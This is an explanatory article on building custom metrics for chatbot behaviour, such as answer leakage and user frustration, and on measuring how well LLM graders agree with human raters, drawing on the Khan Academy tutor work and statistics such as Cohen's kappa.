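# Custom metrics for chatbot behaviour and how far LLM graders agree with human judgement

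## What a custom chatbot metric is and how agreement with people is measured

A custom metric is a score that a developer defines for one property of one chatbot's behaviour. The maker of a maths tutor might count how often the tutor gives away an answer before the student has worked for it. A company with a support bot might count the conversations that leave a user frustrated. Standard benchmarks, by contrast, are fixed sets of test questions that many developers run on many models to compare them.

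People can apply a custom metric by reading transcripts and marking each one, but this is slow and expensive when there are thousands. So developers usually give the job to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that also powers the chatbot. The model receives a transcript and written criteria, and returns a score or a label. A model in this role is called an "LLM grader", "LLM judge" or "LLM-as-a-judge". To find out whether its marks are trustworthy, developers have people mark some of the same transcripts and measure how closely the two sets of marks agree. The choice of measure matters because two graders can both agree with people 95% of the time even if one of them is useless.

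### What general scores leave out

MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, test whether a model can produce the right answer. The maker of a tutoring chatbot needs to know whether it withholds the answer while the student is still working. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 answered questions well but were often weaker as tutors. It cites a 2023 result in which ChatGPT, playing the tutor, revealed the solution 66% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but even a perfect GSM8K score still doesn't show whether a tutor gives away answers.

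Both benchmarks also consist of single questions, so they miss how user and model interact over a conversation, as *RankJudge* (2026) points out. *TurnWise* (2026) compares a model's replies inside longer conversations with the same model's replies to equivalent one-off prompts, and concludes that conversational ability is separate from single-turn ability. Earlier turns matter a great deal when measuring frustration, for example when a user is annoyed at having to ask for the third time to speak to a person.

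Even when a change in behaviour moves a benchmark score, the score seldom shows which behaviour changed. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe developers of coding agents who run a large benchmark, see the overall score shift slightly and cannot tell why. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar problem, in which users report that the product feels worse after an update and the team can only guess and check.

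An older family of automatic scores compares a chatbot's reply with a reference reply written by a person. BLEU counts the short word sequences the two share, while BERTScore uses a language model's internal representations to compare their words by meaning. Neither was built for tutoring. In an example that Maurya and colleagues give their annotators, a tutor asks for 5 times 6 and the student answers 50. The tutor points out that 5 times 10 is 50, says that 5 times 6 is something else, and asks the student to try again. If that is the reference, the reply "Not quite, 5 x 6 is 30" shares several words with it but gives away the answer, while a reply about five boxes of six eggs shares almost none and may be excellent. *MMTutorBench* (2025) and *TutorCaseBench* (2026) both reject overlap scores for this reason. Maurya and colleagues also note that an empty reply such as "Hello" can inflate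 these scores.

A custom metric adds the missing criterion. *MMTutorBench* grades maths tutors on six dimensions, including Solution Scope Control, which penalises replies that give the full solution. Maurya and colleagues label each reply by whether it reveals the final answer, correct or not, and the desired label is "No". *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), a Google report, complained that research groups each evaluated their tutors with their own metrics, which made the approaches hard to compare. This matters less to a developer who is evaluating only one tutor.

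### One grader call

Suppose the property is answer leakage, meaning that the tutor gives away the answer, or a decisive step, too early. A single call to the grader then runs like this:

1. Software takes a transcript from the chatbot's logs and pastes it into a prompt template. AWS's *Create evaluator*, the manual for a commercial grading service, requires at least one placeholder for this purpose. One placeholder can hold the conversation so far and another the reply under evaluation.
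2. The prompt gives the model its role, which is to evaluate a tutor and not to tutor. AWS recommends opening with this line because models can otherwise confuse the two tasks.
3. The prompt states the criterion: "Does the tutor reveal the answer, or a step that makes the rest trivial, before the student has attempted it?"
4. The prompt lists the scale and defines every level on it. For leakage, two levels may do: "leaked" and "held back".
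5. Further instructions settle the awkward cases. Has the tutor leaked anything if the student had already guessed the number? Anthropic also advises giving the model a way out, such as the label "Unknown", for transcripts that lack the necessary information.
6. The model returns a short rationale and one label. Software stores both and counts the labels.

*RETUYT-INCO at BEA 2025 Shared Task* (2025), an entry in a competition for grading AI tutors, prints a full prompt with this layout. The prompt opens by giving the model the role of a critic, then presents the conversation, the criterion and the tutor's reply. The possible labels are "Yes", "To some extent" and "No". For the guidance criterion, "To some extent" is defined as meaning that the tutor offered guidance but some or all of it was incorrect or incomplete. Criteria, levels and boundary rules together make up a rubric, which *From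 Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs.

The order in which a grader writes its reason and score affects the result, as does the grading scale. AWS makes every grader write its reason before its score. A language model produces text from left to right, so the reason can influence the score only if it comes first. In either order, the reason helps a developer find odd verdicts, but it doesn't prove how the model reached them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found the strongest overall agreement between people and LLM graders on 0–5 and the weakest on 0–10. AWS suggests that a developer who is unsure should start with two levels.

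### Scores, comparisons and checklists

The call above scores one response on its own (pointwise grading). A grader can also compare two responses and choose the better one (pairwise grading). *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested both methods on the same 403 pairs, in which one response appropriately used what the chatbot knew about the user and the other did not. When five LLM graders scored each response from 1 to 5, they gave the appropriate response the higher score in 63.0% of pairs and gave both the same score in 35.9%. When they compared the two directly, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time.

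The gap is smaller than it looks because nearly all of pointwise grading's misses in these figures were ties, and breaking those ties at random would have raised its result to about 81%. Comparison still does better, but it only shows which response is better, not whether the worse one used too much or too little of the user's history. A support team also can't use it to measure what share of last week's conversations went badly, since the better of two conversations may still be bad. *SCAN* (2025) rejects pairwise grading because the number of comparisons rises with the square of the number of models. Ten versions of a chatbot make 45 pairs.

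A checklist breaks the judgement into yes/no criteria. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of grading: holistic, which gives one overall verdict; analytic, which scores each dimension separately; and atomic, in which the grader decides whether a criterion is met, not how fully. In Anthropic's example of a refund for a frustrated customer, an LLM grader checks statements such as "Resolution was clearly explained", while ordinary code checks that the refund went through and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. The checklist also needs a rule for combining the results. In one of AWS's templates, a conversation passes only if every statement is true.

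Checklists also show where a grader is weak, provided that developers check agreement on each item as well as overall. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three LLMs voted on how safely chatbots had answered users who showed signs of psychosis. Their majority vote agreed with the human consensus at κ = 0.74 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.97 on the item about failing to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on the item about embellishing.

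A developer also has to choose how much of the conversation each verdict covers. AWS lets developers grade a single tool call, a single reply or the whole session. Grading each reply helps locate where things went wrong, but it misses properties that only appear across several replies. For example, four hints in a row may each be fair but together give away the solution. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports a similar problem with its own tutor rubric, which asked the grader to rate the learner's growth after a tutor's reply, although the grader could not see the learner's next turn. The paper also found that whole-conversation scores correlated with per-turn scores at 0.907, so most of the whole-conversation rubric was redundant. The revision kept only three whole-conversation dimensions, all about how the teaching developed.

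### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the LLM grader and the people give the same label. In an invented example, people read 1,000 conversations with a support bot and mark 50 as frustrated. The first LLM grader never flags a conversation, so it misses all 50, but its raw agreement is 95% because it matches the people on the 950 calm ones.

The second grader flags 80 conversations. People also saw frustration in 40 of them (true positives), and the other 40 are false alarms. The grader misses 10 conversations in which people saw frustration. Both the grader and the people call the remaining 910 calm, so they agree on 950 of 1,000 conversations, which is again 95%.

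Cohen's kappa (κ) tells the two graders apart by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. The first grader uses the label "calm" every time and the people use it 95% of the time, so $p_e$ = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 and κ = 0. The second grader uses "calm" 92% of the time, so $p_e$ = 0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878 and κ = 0.072 / 0.122, or about 0.59.

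Researchers often report raw agreement first, but it can make a grader look much better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM graders on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers. For every grader, raw agreement was about 34 to 41 percentage points higher than κ. The best grader by κ, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a κ of 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can explain only part of this gap. With three equally common labels (first better, second better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and a raw agreement of 0.849 would correspond to a κ of about 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while κ presumably includes them, so the two numbers would cover different items. Their advice to report κ as the headline figure still seems right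 for labels without an order, such as "frustrated" and "calm".

κ has trouble of its own when one label is very rare. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), raters agreed on 99.0% of items for one dimension and κ averaged only 0.17, because 99.3% of the items carried the same label and a handful of disagreements decided the result. The study made a different coefficient, AC1, its main measure for that reason. If both raters give every item the same label, κ becomes zero divided by zero; *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) records such cases as 0. A sample of 100 support conversations, with five frustrated ones to be expected, is therefore a poor basis for any κ.

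For yes/no labels, it helps to look at the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of true cases that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The second grader has a sensitivity of 40/50, a specificity of 910/950 and a precision of 40/80, so half of its flags are wrong. The last column of the table shows the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 conversations of which 500 are frustrated.

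| | Never flags | Flags 80 | Same error rates, 500 frustrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| Cohen's κ | 0 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's α | −0.03 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Precision | undefined | 50% | 95% |

The grader is the same in the last two columns, but raw agreement falls while κ and precision rise. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object to all three metrics because they can change when the grader doesn't. They prefer balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, and show that the choice of metric can change which grader is selected. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Grader A flagged 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the other responses, while grader B flagged 57% and passed 92%. B scored higher than A on raw agreement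 (0.90 to 0.85) but lower on balanced accuracy (0.75 to 0.81). Collot and colleagues want graders mainly for comparing how often different models misbehave, and A is the better choice for that purpose. A team that must read every flagged conversation might still pick B, because it wrongly flags fewer responses.

They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true label is known. That is fair for a test with an answer key, but frustration has no answer key. The human label is itself a judgement that a second person might not share, so careful studies also report how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which grades chatbot replies for violations of a rubric, reports κ = 0.71 between its LLM grader and people, and 0.76 between people.

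Cohen's κ handles two raters who have both labelled everything. Real labelling is messier: three teachers may share a pile of transcripts, each skipping some. Krippendorff's alpha (α) covers this case, with any number of raters and with gaps in the data:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated from all raters' labels pooled together. Because of this pooling, the grader that never flags anything scores slightly below zero in the table.

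α can also count a large disagreement as worse than a small one, and this matters for ordered labels such as a five-point frustration scale. Plain κ treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted κ repairs this by penalising each disagreement according to its distance. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), an LLM grader's marks on one ordered scale were within one level of the human marks for 98.5% of 135 examples, and the weighted κ was 0.84.

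Rank correlation suits totals and long numerical scales. Spearman's version turns each rater's scores into ranks and measures how closely the two orderings match, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) uses κ for each checklist item and Spearman's correlation for the total scores. Correlation alone can mislead, because a grader that rates every conversation exactly one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores themselves rather than their ranks, only as a first filter and then requires κ as well.

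Published studies measure agreement in different ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, lists nine common measures, including raw agreement, κ, α and several correlations. It could chart raw agreement for 13 studies and κ for 10. A figure such as "85% agreement" is hard to interpret without knowing the measure, the kind of label and how common each label was.

People who work with these figures disagree about how far to rely on them. Some hold that capable LLM graders now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, and can therefore replace human raters. Others hold that agreement on one task is weak evidence of agreement on another, so developers must first calibrate each grader with human labels from its own task. Still others argue that even high agreement does not make a metric valid, because the raters and the grader may apply the same mistaken definition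 of frustration or good tutoring.

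## How a developer turns a behaviour into a scored metric

A developer has to decide what a grader should look for before anyone can measure whether it agrees with people. This often starts with a vague complaint, such as a teacher's remark that a tutoring chatbot gives too much away. The developer then has to turn the complaint into instructions clear enough that two strangers applying them to the same transcript would usually choose the same label.

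### Reading transcripts and naming the construct

A developer starts by reading transcripts. Husain and Shankar (2025) call this error analysis in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* and consider it the most important activity in evaluation, because it shows developers which metrics they need. A team gathers representative conversations, or generates synthetic ones if the product has no users yet. A reader writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong in each conversation and sorts the notes into types of failure.

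Husain and Shankar would ideally give the reading to one person who has the final say. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide that draws on work with more than 30 companies, also begins with one principal domain expert. In its procedure, the team fixes the errors this expert finds before building a grader, which can save a lot of work. If a tutor leaks answers because of a careless line in its instructions, deleting the line is easier than building a grader to measure the leaks. But with only one expert's labels, the team can't tell how far two competent people would agree.

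Notes on a maths tutor might include "gave the answer", "did the hard step for the student" and "refused to help at all". The first two are both answer leakage. The third needs its own metric, because a tutor that refuses every request never leaks an answer.

The property a metric is meant to measure is called its construct. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides documentation templates for LLM graders, which developers use to record the concept they want to measure, the criteria that represent it, and the limits of those criteria. It also warns against letting the grader's abilities determine what is measured. For example, a team may measure frustration by counting swear words because they are easy to detect, although many frustrated users repeat themselves or leave instead.

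### Writing the definition

A definition has to refer to things that a reader can see in the transcript, and nobody can see "too much". Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, give each criterion four parts: the conditions under which it applies, the criterion itself, boundaries that separate it from similar cases, and examples. With these parts, "the tutor should not give too much away" could become the following rubric:

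- It applies to every tutor reply sent before the student has solved the current problem.
- A reply fails if it states the final answer or carries out a step that the student has not attempted. Otherwise it passes.
- Repeating a result that the student has already found is not a leak. Neither is a worked example with different numbers. Naming the next operation is a leak unless the student has already tried that step.

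For the examples, suppose the problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and the student has written only "I'm stuck".

| Tutor's reply | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What happens to x on the left side? Which part would you undo first?" | Pass | The student still has to choose the step and carry it out. |
| "Subtract 5 from both sides and you get 3x = 15. What is x?" | Fail | The tutor carries out the main step and leaves one easy division. |
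| "Try subtracting 5 from both sides." | Borderline, fails under this rubric | The tutor chooses the operation but leaves the arithmetic to the student, who has not yet tried anything. |

The borderline reply is the most useful of the three. Two good teachers could disagree about it, and another team might reasonably let it pass with younger students, for example. The metric needs one written decision, because otherwise each rater will decide alone and their disagreement will look like noise. The rule also determines what the grader must see. The grader can't judge whether the student has already tried a step unless the prompt includes the earlier conversation.

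### Choosing a unit, a scale and the right kind of check

The rubric above judges one reply at a time, but a metric for frustration usually needs the whole conversation. *FlexEval*, by Christie, Moreau-Pernet and colleagues, presents an open-source tool that tests educational chatbots and can score either single replies or whole conversations.

*AI Evals*, another practitioners' guide, recommends pass or fail over ratings from 1 to 5. AWS similarly advises developers to start with two levels if they are unsure. More levels make sense if the team would act differently on the middle ones and can describe each level well enough for people to tell them apart.

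FlexEval distinguishes "function metrics", short Python functions that take text and return a number, from rubrics that an LLM grader applies. Code is the better choice when the criterion is exact, such as a reply's length, format or reading level, or whether it contains a required sentence. Code costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time, and can be read by a colleague who wants to see what it does. People are worse than code at some of these checks. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of nine practitioners, several of whom didn't trust their own grades on criteria such as word count.

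Keyword checks work poorly when people can express the same thing in many ways. Shankar and colleagues describe an automated tool whose Python function tried to catch negative product descriptions by searching for phrases such as "never order" and "disappointed". They call this unrealistic, and their own tool used an LLM grader instead. A search for "speak to a human" would find some frustrated users of a support bot but miss one who writes that this is the third time they've typed their order number.

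An exact-answer check for leakage can produce both false positives and false negatives. The answer to 3x + 5 = 20 is 5, so a search for "5" flags any reply that quotes the equation. The same search would miss "divide fifteen by three", even though that hint leaves the student almost nothing to do.

A metric can also combine code with an LLM grader. Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free online lessons and exercises, measures whether its tutor gives away the final answer before the student submits an attempt. An LLM grader decides whether the tutor has given away the answer, and ordinary software can record the submission. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) also describe replacing an LLM with simple code inside the product itself. They wanted to skip a time-consuming maths check in conversations without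 maths. An LLM classifier cut the time to a full response by 6.9%, while a rule that looked up the subject of the course cut it by 6.1%. They launched the rule because it was simpler.

### Labels, prompt and a fresh test

Once the rubric exists, at least two people should label the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels, then discuss the cases where they disagree. If the rubric doesn't cover a case, they add a rule, because a majority vote would settle that transcript but wouldn't help the next rater with a similar one.

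Teams often pick these transcripts deliberately so that rare behaviour appears often enough to discuss. This is sensible for writing a rubric, but the team needs a second, random sample to estimate how common the behaviour is and how the grader will perform on ordinary traffic.

The rubric then becomes the core of the grader's prompt. The developer runs the prompt on labelled transcripts, reads the disagreements, and rewrites an instruction or adds an example. Each change fits the prompt more closely to those transcripts, so agreement on them tends to overstate agreement on new ones. Yoshida and colleagues avoid this by using 60% of their documents to learn a rubric, 20% to choose between versions and 20% for the final score. They keep all comments on one document in the same part. A chatbot developer would be wise to do the same with all of one user's conversations.

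A grader can also match people's labels without applying the rubric, because its own idea of a good answer resembles theirs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests for this by reversing the rubric and keeping the conversation and reply the same. A grader that applies the rubric should then reverse its verdict. On a sample of 1,000 health conversations, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies from the model Gemma and 32.2% for replies from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed rubrics, and some of them may have been poor opposites, though probably not enough to explain so many failures. A developer can run this test on a few dozen transcripts without any new human labels.

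### Khan Academy's engagement metric

Khan Academy launched an LLM tutor called Khanmigo in 2023 and wanted to know whether students were thinking during their conversations with it. Message counts couldn't show this, because a student can type "idk" twenty times without thinking. *Cognitive Engagement in GenAI Tutor Conversations* (Weatherholtz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) describes the metric the organisation built instead.

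It rests on ICAP, a learning science theory that Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie set out in 2014. The letters stand for four levels of engagement: interactive, constructive, active and passive. Passive learners take in information by listening or reading. Active learners do something with it, such as underlining or copying steps, but add nothing new. Constructive learners produce something of their own, such as an explanation or an inference. Interactive learners do this in pairs, with each building on the other's ideas. The theory predicts that learning deepens with each level from passive to interactive.

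Weatherholtz and colleagues dropped the interactive level because it describes peers who work something out together, whereas Khanmigo is supposed to know the material already. They defined the other three by what a student types:

- A passive student guesses, fishes for the answer or replies with "yes", "no" or "help".
- An active student follows the tutor's procedure mechanically and contributes no new information.
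- A constructive student asks targeted questions, explains their reasoning or draws inferences.

The examples come from a problem about the price of bananas. The student labelled active types "multiply" and works out that two pounds cost $0.98. The student labelled constructive first divides the wrong way round, tries again after a hint, and explains that three of the options fit because each gives the same price per pound. Constructive is the higher label despite the mistake, so the rubric measures engagement separately from correctness.

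Two experts gave each of 106 conversations one label for the student's dominant behaviour. The researchers chose the conversations to cover a wide range of behaviour, so the sample was not random. They measured agreement, settled disputes and refined the rubric until agreement was high. GrowthBook's *What I Learned from Khan Academy About A/B Testing AI*, a software vendor's account of a talk by Khan Academy's head of data, gives the figure as 85%.

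The team then turned the rubric into a prompt for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The prompt gives the model the role of a critic and lists typical behaviour for each level, with sample messages. The model must read the whole conversation before judging, then give a rating from 1 to 10, where 2–4 means passive, 5–7 active and 8–10 constructive. It must also count the student's turns at each level and list its evidence. The prescribed output puts the rating before the evidence, the opposite of the order AWS enforces.

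The paper reports agreement separately for each level, treating it as a yes/no label:

| Level | Two experts, 107 conversations: raw agreement | α | Expert 1 and LLM, 344 conversations: raw agreement | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 93% | 0.755 | 90% | 0.796 |
| Active | 85% | 0.667 | 87% | 0.688 |
| Constructive | 88% | 0.754 | 94% | 0.796 |

Weatherholtz and colleagues conclude that the LLM performed about as well as the experts, "if not slightly better". The table doesn't support "slightly better", because the two comparisons use different sets of conversations with different mixtures of labels. The two experts both chose "constructive" in 37% of their shared conversations, while expert 1 and the LLM both chose it in 16% of theirs. They don't explain how expert 1 came to label so many more conversations than the original 106.

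The team probably tuned the prompt on the same conversations that it used to report agreement. The researchers changed the instructions and examples until they reached "suitable" agreement with the human labels, and the paper mentions no separate test set. According to GrowthBook, the team also gave the grader examples from the labelled data. The α values for the LLM are therefore probably somewhat too high, though nobody can tell by how much without fresh labels.

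The non-random sample matters most for the rarest level, "constructive". Across about 211,000 question attempts on which students used the tutor, the grader gave this label to 0.7% of conversations. In the labelled set, it wrongly gave the label to 6 of the 272 conversations that expert 1 placed at other levels, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. The rate in ordinary use must be lower, because a 2% rate would produce more "constructive" labels than the grader gave in total. But even a rate of 0.35% would make about half of those labels wrong, and the paper reports no agreement figure for a random sample that could rule this out.

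The low share itself is plausible. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee, found that students mostly sent bare answers or clicked on suggested prompts.

Weatherholtz and colleagues also checked whether the labels predict anything about learning. Their outcome was next-item correctness, meaning whether a student answers the next question on the same skill correctly. In simplified form, their model was:

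$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(\text{next item correct}) = \beta E + \alpha_{\text{student}} + \alpha_{\text{skill}} + \text{controls}$$

The left side is the log odds of a correct answer, and $E$ is the level of engagement in the conversation. The term $\alpha_{\text{student}}$ accounts for everything stable about a student, such as general ability, so the model effectively compares each student with themselves on different occasions. The term $\alpha_{\text{skill}}$ accounts for the difficulty of the skill. The controls include the student's earlier mastery and the length of the conversation.

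Students were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to get the next item right after an active conversation than after a passive one, and about 10 points more likely after a constructive one. Both differences were statistically significant in the larger sample of 2,168 students, but not in the full model for the smaller sample of 191 students who had shown all three levels. The difference between active and constructive was not significant either.

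This is better evidence for the metric than agreement alone because it connects the label to something outside the transcript. It is still only a correlation, since students may both explain more and answer better on days when they feel motivated, and the model can't control for that. Students also used the tutor again on about 60% of the next items, so some of the apparent learning may be due to further help.

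### Why the rubric keeps changing

Khan Academy's experts revised their rubric after they started labelling with it. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but the grading leads them to change those criteria. Shankar's team observed this in 2024 while testing EvalGen, a prototype that helped developers write checks for LLM outputs.

EvalGen used GPT-4 to suggest yes/no criteria, which the developer could edit. GPT-4 then wrote several candidate checks for each criterion, either in Python or as a prompt for an LLM grader. While waiting, the developer graded individual outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen kept the candidates that best matched those grades.

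EvalGen's results were modest. On 100 product descriptions, its four checks caught 73% of the bad ones, while nine checks from a fully automatic predecessor caught 49%. Each set also wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 outputs from a medical task, the two tools performed equally, catching a third of the bad ones. Today's models would presumably write better checks. The observations of how nine practitioners used EvalGen have stayed relevant longer than the tool itself.

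The practitioners graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

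Another criterion banned hashtags. One participant thought this meant "Nike" should not appear at all if the tweet contained only "#Nike", while another wanted to keep "Nike" and remove only the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," a third participant said.

Nine people using the tool for at most 40 minutes is weak evidence for a general rule, and with more practice they might have stopped changing some of their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 people with experience of LLM graders work on tasks such as scoring essays and screening job applications for *Who's Keeping Score?*, which shares several researchers with the EvalGen study. These participants also discovered their criteria as they worked.

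A developer can't fully settle a rubric in advance, but can keep it unchanged for a while. The developer labels a first batch of transcripts, revises the rubric, relabels those transcripts, and then freezes that version for the final test. Without relabelling, the reference labels would mix old and new standards, and disagreements caused by that mix would be counted as grader errors.

The two kinds of change that Shankar and colleagues saw should also be treated differently. Settling what counts as a hashtag makes a criterion clearer, but moving from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" lowers the standard to match what the model already does. Similarly, a team that has read two hundred leaky tutoring transcripts could start to regard small leaks as normal, and its leakage score would then improve even though the tutor hadn't changed.

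### Help with writing rubrics

Some tools published in 2026 help people examine the rubric itself. *RubricCraft* (2026) holds the grader fixed and audits the written criteria it receives, whereas earlier work mostly audited the grader. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, grade a user's rubric with a second rubric, which has three criteria:

- Do the criteria fit the purpose of the task?
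- Can a reader tell the levels apart?
- Is the wording descriptive enough?

Bai and colleagues tested a system that explains each score and suggests a rewritten rubric. They asked 36 people to write two rubrics each, one for advertising copy and one for public speaking. Those who used the full system ended with an average score of 86.3 out of 100. People who saw the same second rubric without explanations reached 79.7, and those who received only general comments reached 78.4. The system didn't make the work significantly faster.

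An LLM gave all these scores. Bai and colleagues compared their grader with two human experts on essays, but not on rubrics. They also didn't test whether a higher-scoring rubric helps an LLM grader agree more closely with people. The three criteria are still a handy checklist before labelling starts.

Yoshida and colleagues start from comments that experts have written in the margins of documents. An LLM drafts a rubric from part of these comments, and a second step uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about those same passages. Where the prediction differs from the real comment, the system revises the criterion responsible. This process runs for ten rounds. On research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine, and one of the new criteria marks down literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

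Across nine tasks, the average score for predicted comments on the final test documents rose from 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric to 4.93 with the refined one. Most of that gain came from seven tasks in which an LLM had written the "expert" comments from an existing rubric, which is presumably easier to recover than an expert's unwritten taste. On the two tasks with real comments, the scores rose only from 3.00 to 3.42 and from 7.98 to 8.71. Here too, an LLM judged the predictions. The method may be a good way for a company whose teachers or support staff have commented on transcripts for years to get a first draft of a rubric, which people should then check.

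Attune, a system by Chopra and colleagues, also begins with examples. It compares records with one another, assigns scores from the comparisons, and then writes criteria and rules that the user can edit. When users disagree with a score, they can enter their own, and these corrections build up into a small test set. But a set made up mainly of corrected mistakes will make the grader look worse than it is on ordinary records. If the user then adjusts the rules to fit those corrections, the same set will make the grader look better than it is.

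### Monitoring the metric in use

A finished metric has two main uses. One is to test new versions of the chatbot before release. With FlexEval, developers save conversations that went badly and rerun the opening turns on the new version. Khan Academy has a set of 63 such cases in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer. An LLM grader found them in a random sample of real conversations, and a human expert confirmed each one. The set therefore excludes any leaks that the grader overlooks, which Udeshi and colleagues put at 29% of leaks.

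Developers also use the metric to monitor the chatbot in live use. According to GrowthBook, Khan Academy's engagement grader labels about 20% of Khanmigo's chats every night. Khan Academy also uses the metric to decide which changes to keep, by giving some conversations the new version and others the old one. It adopts a change if the probability that the change improves the target metric exceeds 95% and no other tracked metric gets worse.

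One of these experiments shows why a team needs more than one metric. Udeshi and colleagues shortened the guidance that a separate maths component passed to the tutor. Giveaways of the final answer fell by 85.5%, but the engagement score also fell by 18%. The researchers think this happened because students who no longer received the answer kept asking for it, and the grader counts such requests as passive. A team using only one of these metrics would have accepted or rejected the change depending on which one it chose. Next-item correctness did not change significantly, so the experiment doesn't settle whether students learned more.

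A change in the grader can also move the score, even if the chatbot stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by replacing the grader with a smaller model and, separately, by telling the original model to choose the lower score in borderline cases. Either change could look like a decline in the chatbot. A developer can catch this by rerunning the grader on a fixed set of labelled transcripts after every change to the grader's model or prompt.

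Users also adapt to updates. Udeshi and colleagues found that some students try to coax answers out of Khanmigo and quickly find new ways when an update blocks the old ones. The leakage score improves at first and then loses part of the gain. The new tricks may also produce leaks that the team didn't anticipate when writing the rubric, so it has to read transcripts again.

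## The view that capable graders can stand in for human raters

A team can write a rubric after reading a few hundred transcripts, but it may then want to apply it to thousands of new conversations every week. Some researchers think a capable LLM can do this in place of human raters. People would still write the rubric and check a small sample of the LLM's labels.

### The argument for replacement

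Judging a response is often easier than writing one. Someone who couldn't teach algebra can still notice that a tutor has given away the answer. An LLM grader also has help the tutor lacked, such as a written rubric and, if the developer supplies it, the correct answer.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), however, found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 could misjudge maths problems that it was able to solve. In one problem, the correct total for a shopper's books was $280. One chatbot answered $115 and another $295, and GPT-4, as the grader, made an arithmetic error and declared $295 correct. When the researchers asked it the question separately, it answered $280. In a test with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 gradings. This fell to 6 when it had to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt included an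 answer that it had worked out separately. Current models rarely get such sums wrong, but giving the grader a correct answer is still an easy precaution.

Human raters are also slow and expensive. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 91,000 verdicts on chatbot replies, while people labelled 270 replies to check it.

Human raters are not consistent either. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 labels from 186 physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases, even though most cases had only two raters. A few careless physicians can't explain this, because removing the votes of the seven most unusual raters lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

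This inconsistency supports the most important argument for LLM graders. Any metric based on human labels already depends on who happened to read the transcripts. If a grader agrees with a person as often as a second person would, replacing the second person with the grader should lose little. One gap in this argument is that when several people share the work, their individual leanings partly cancel out, while a single grader applies the same leaning to every transcript.

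### The 2023 result

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Zheng and colleagues' main experiments. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, maths and role-play. Six chatbots answered them, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed with the order.

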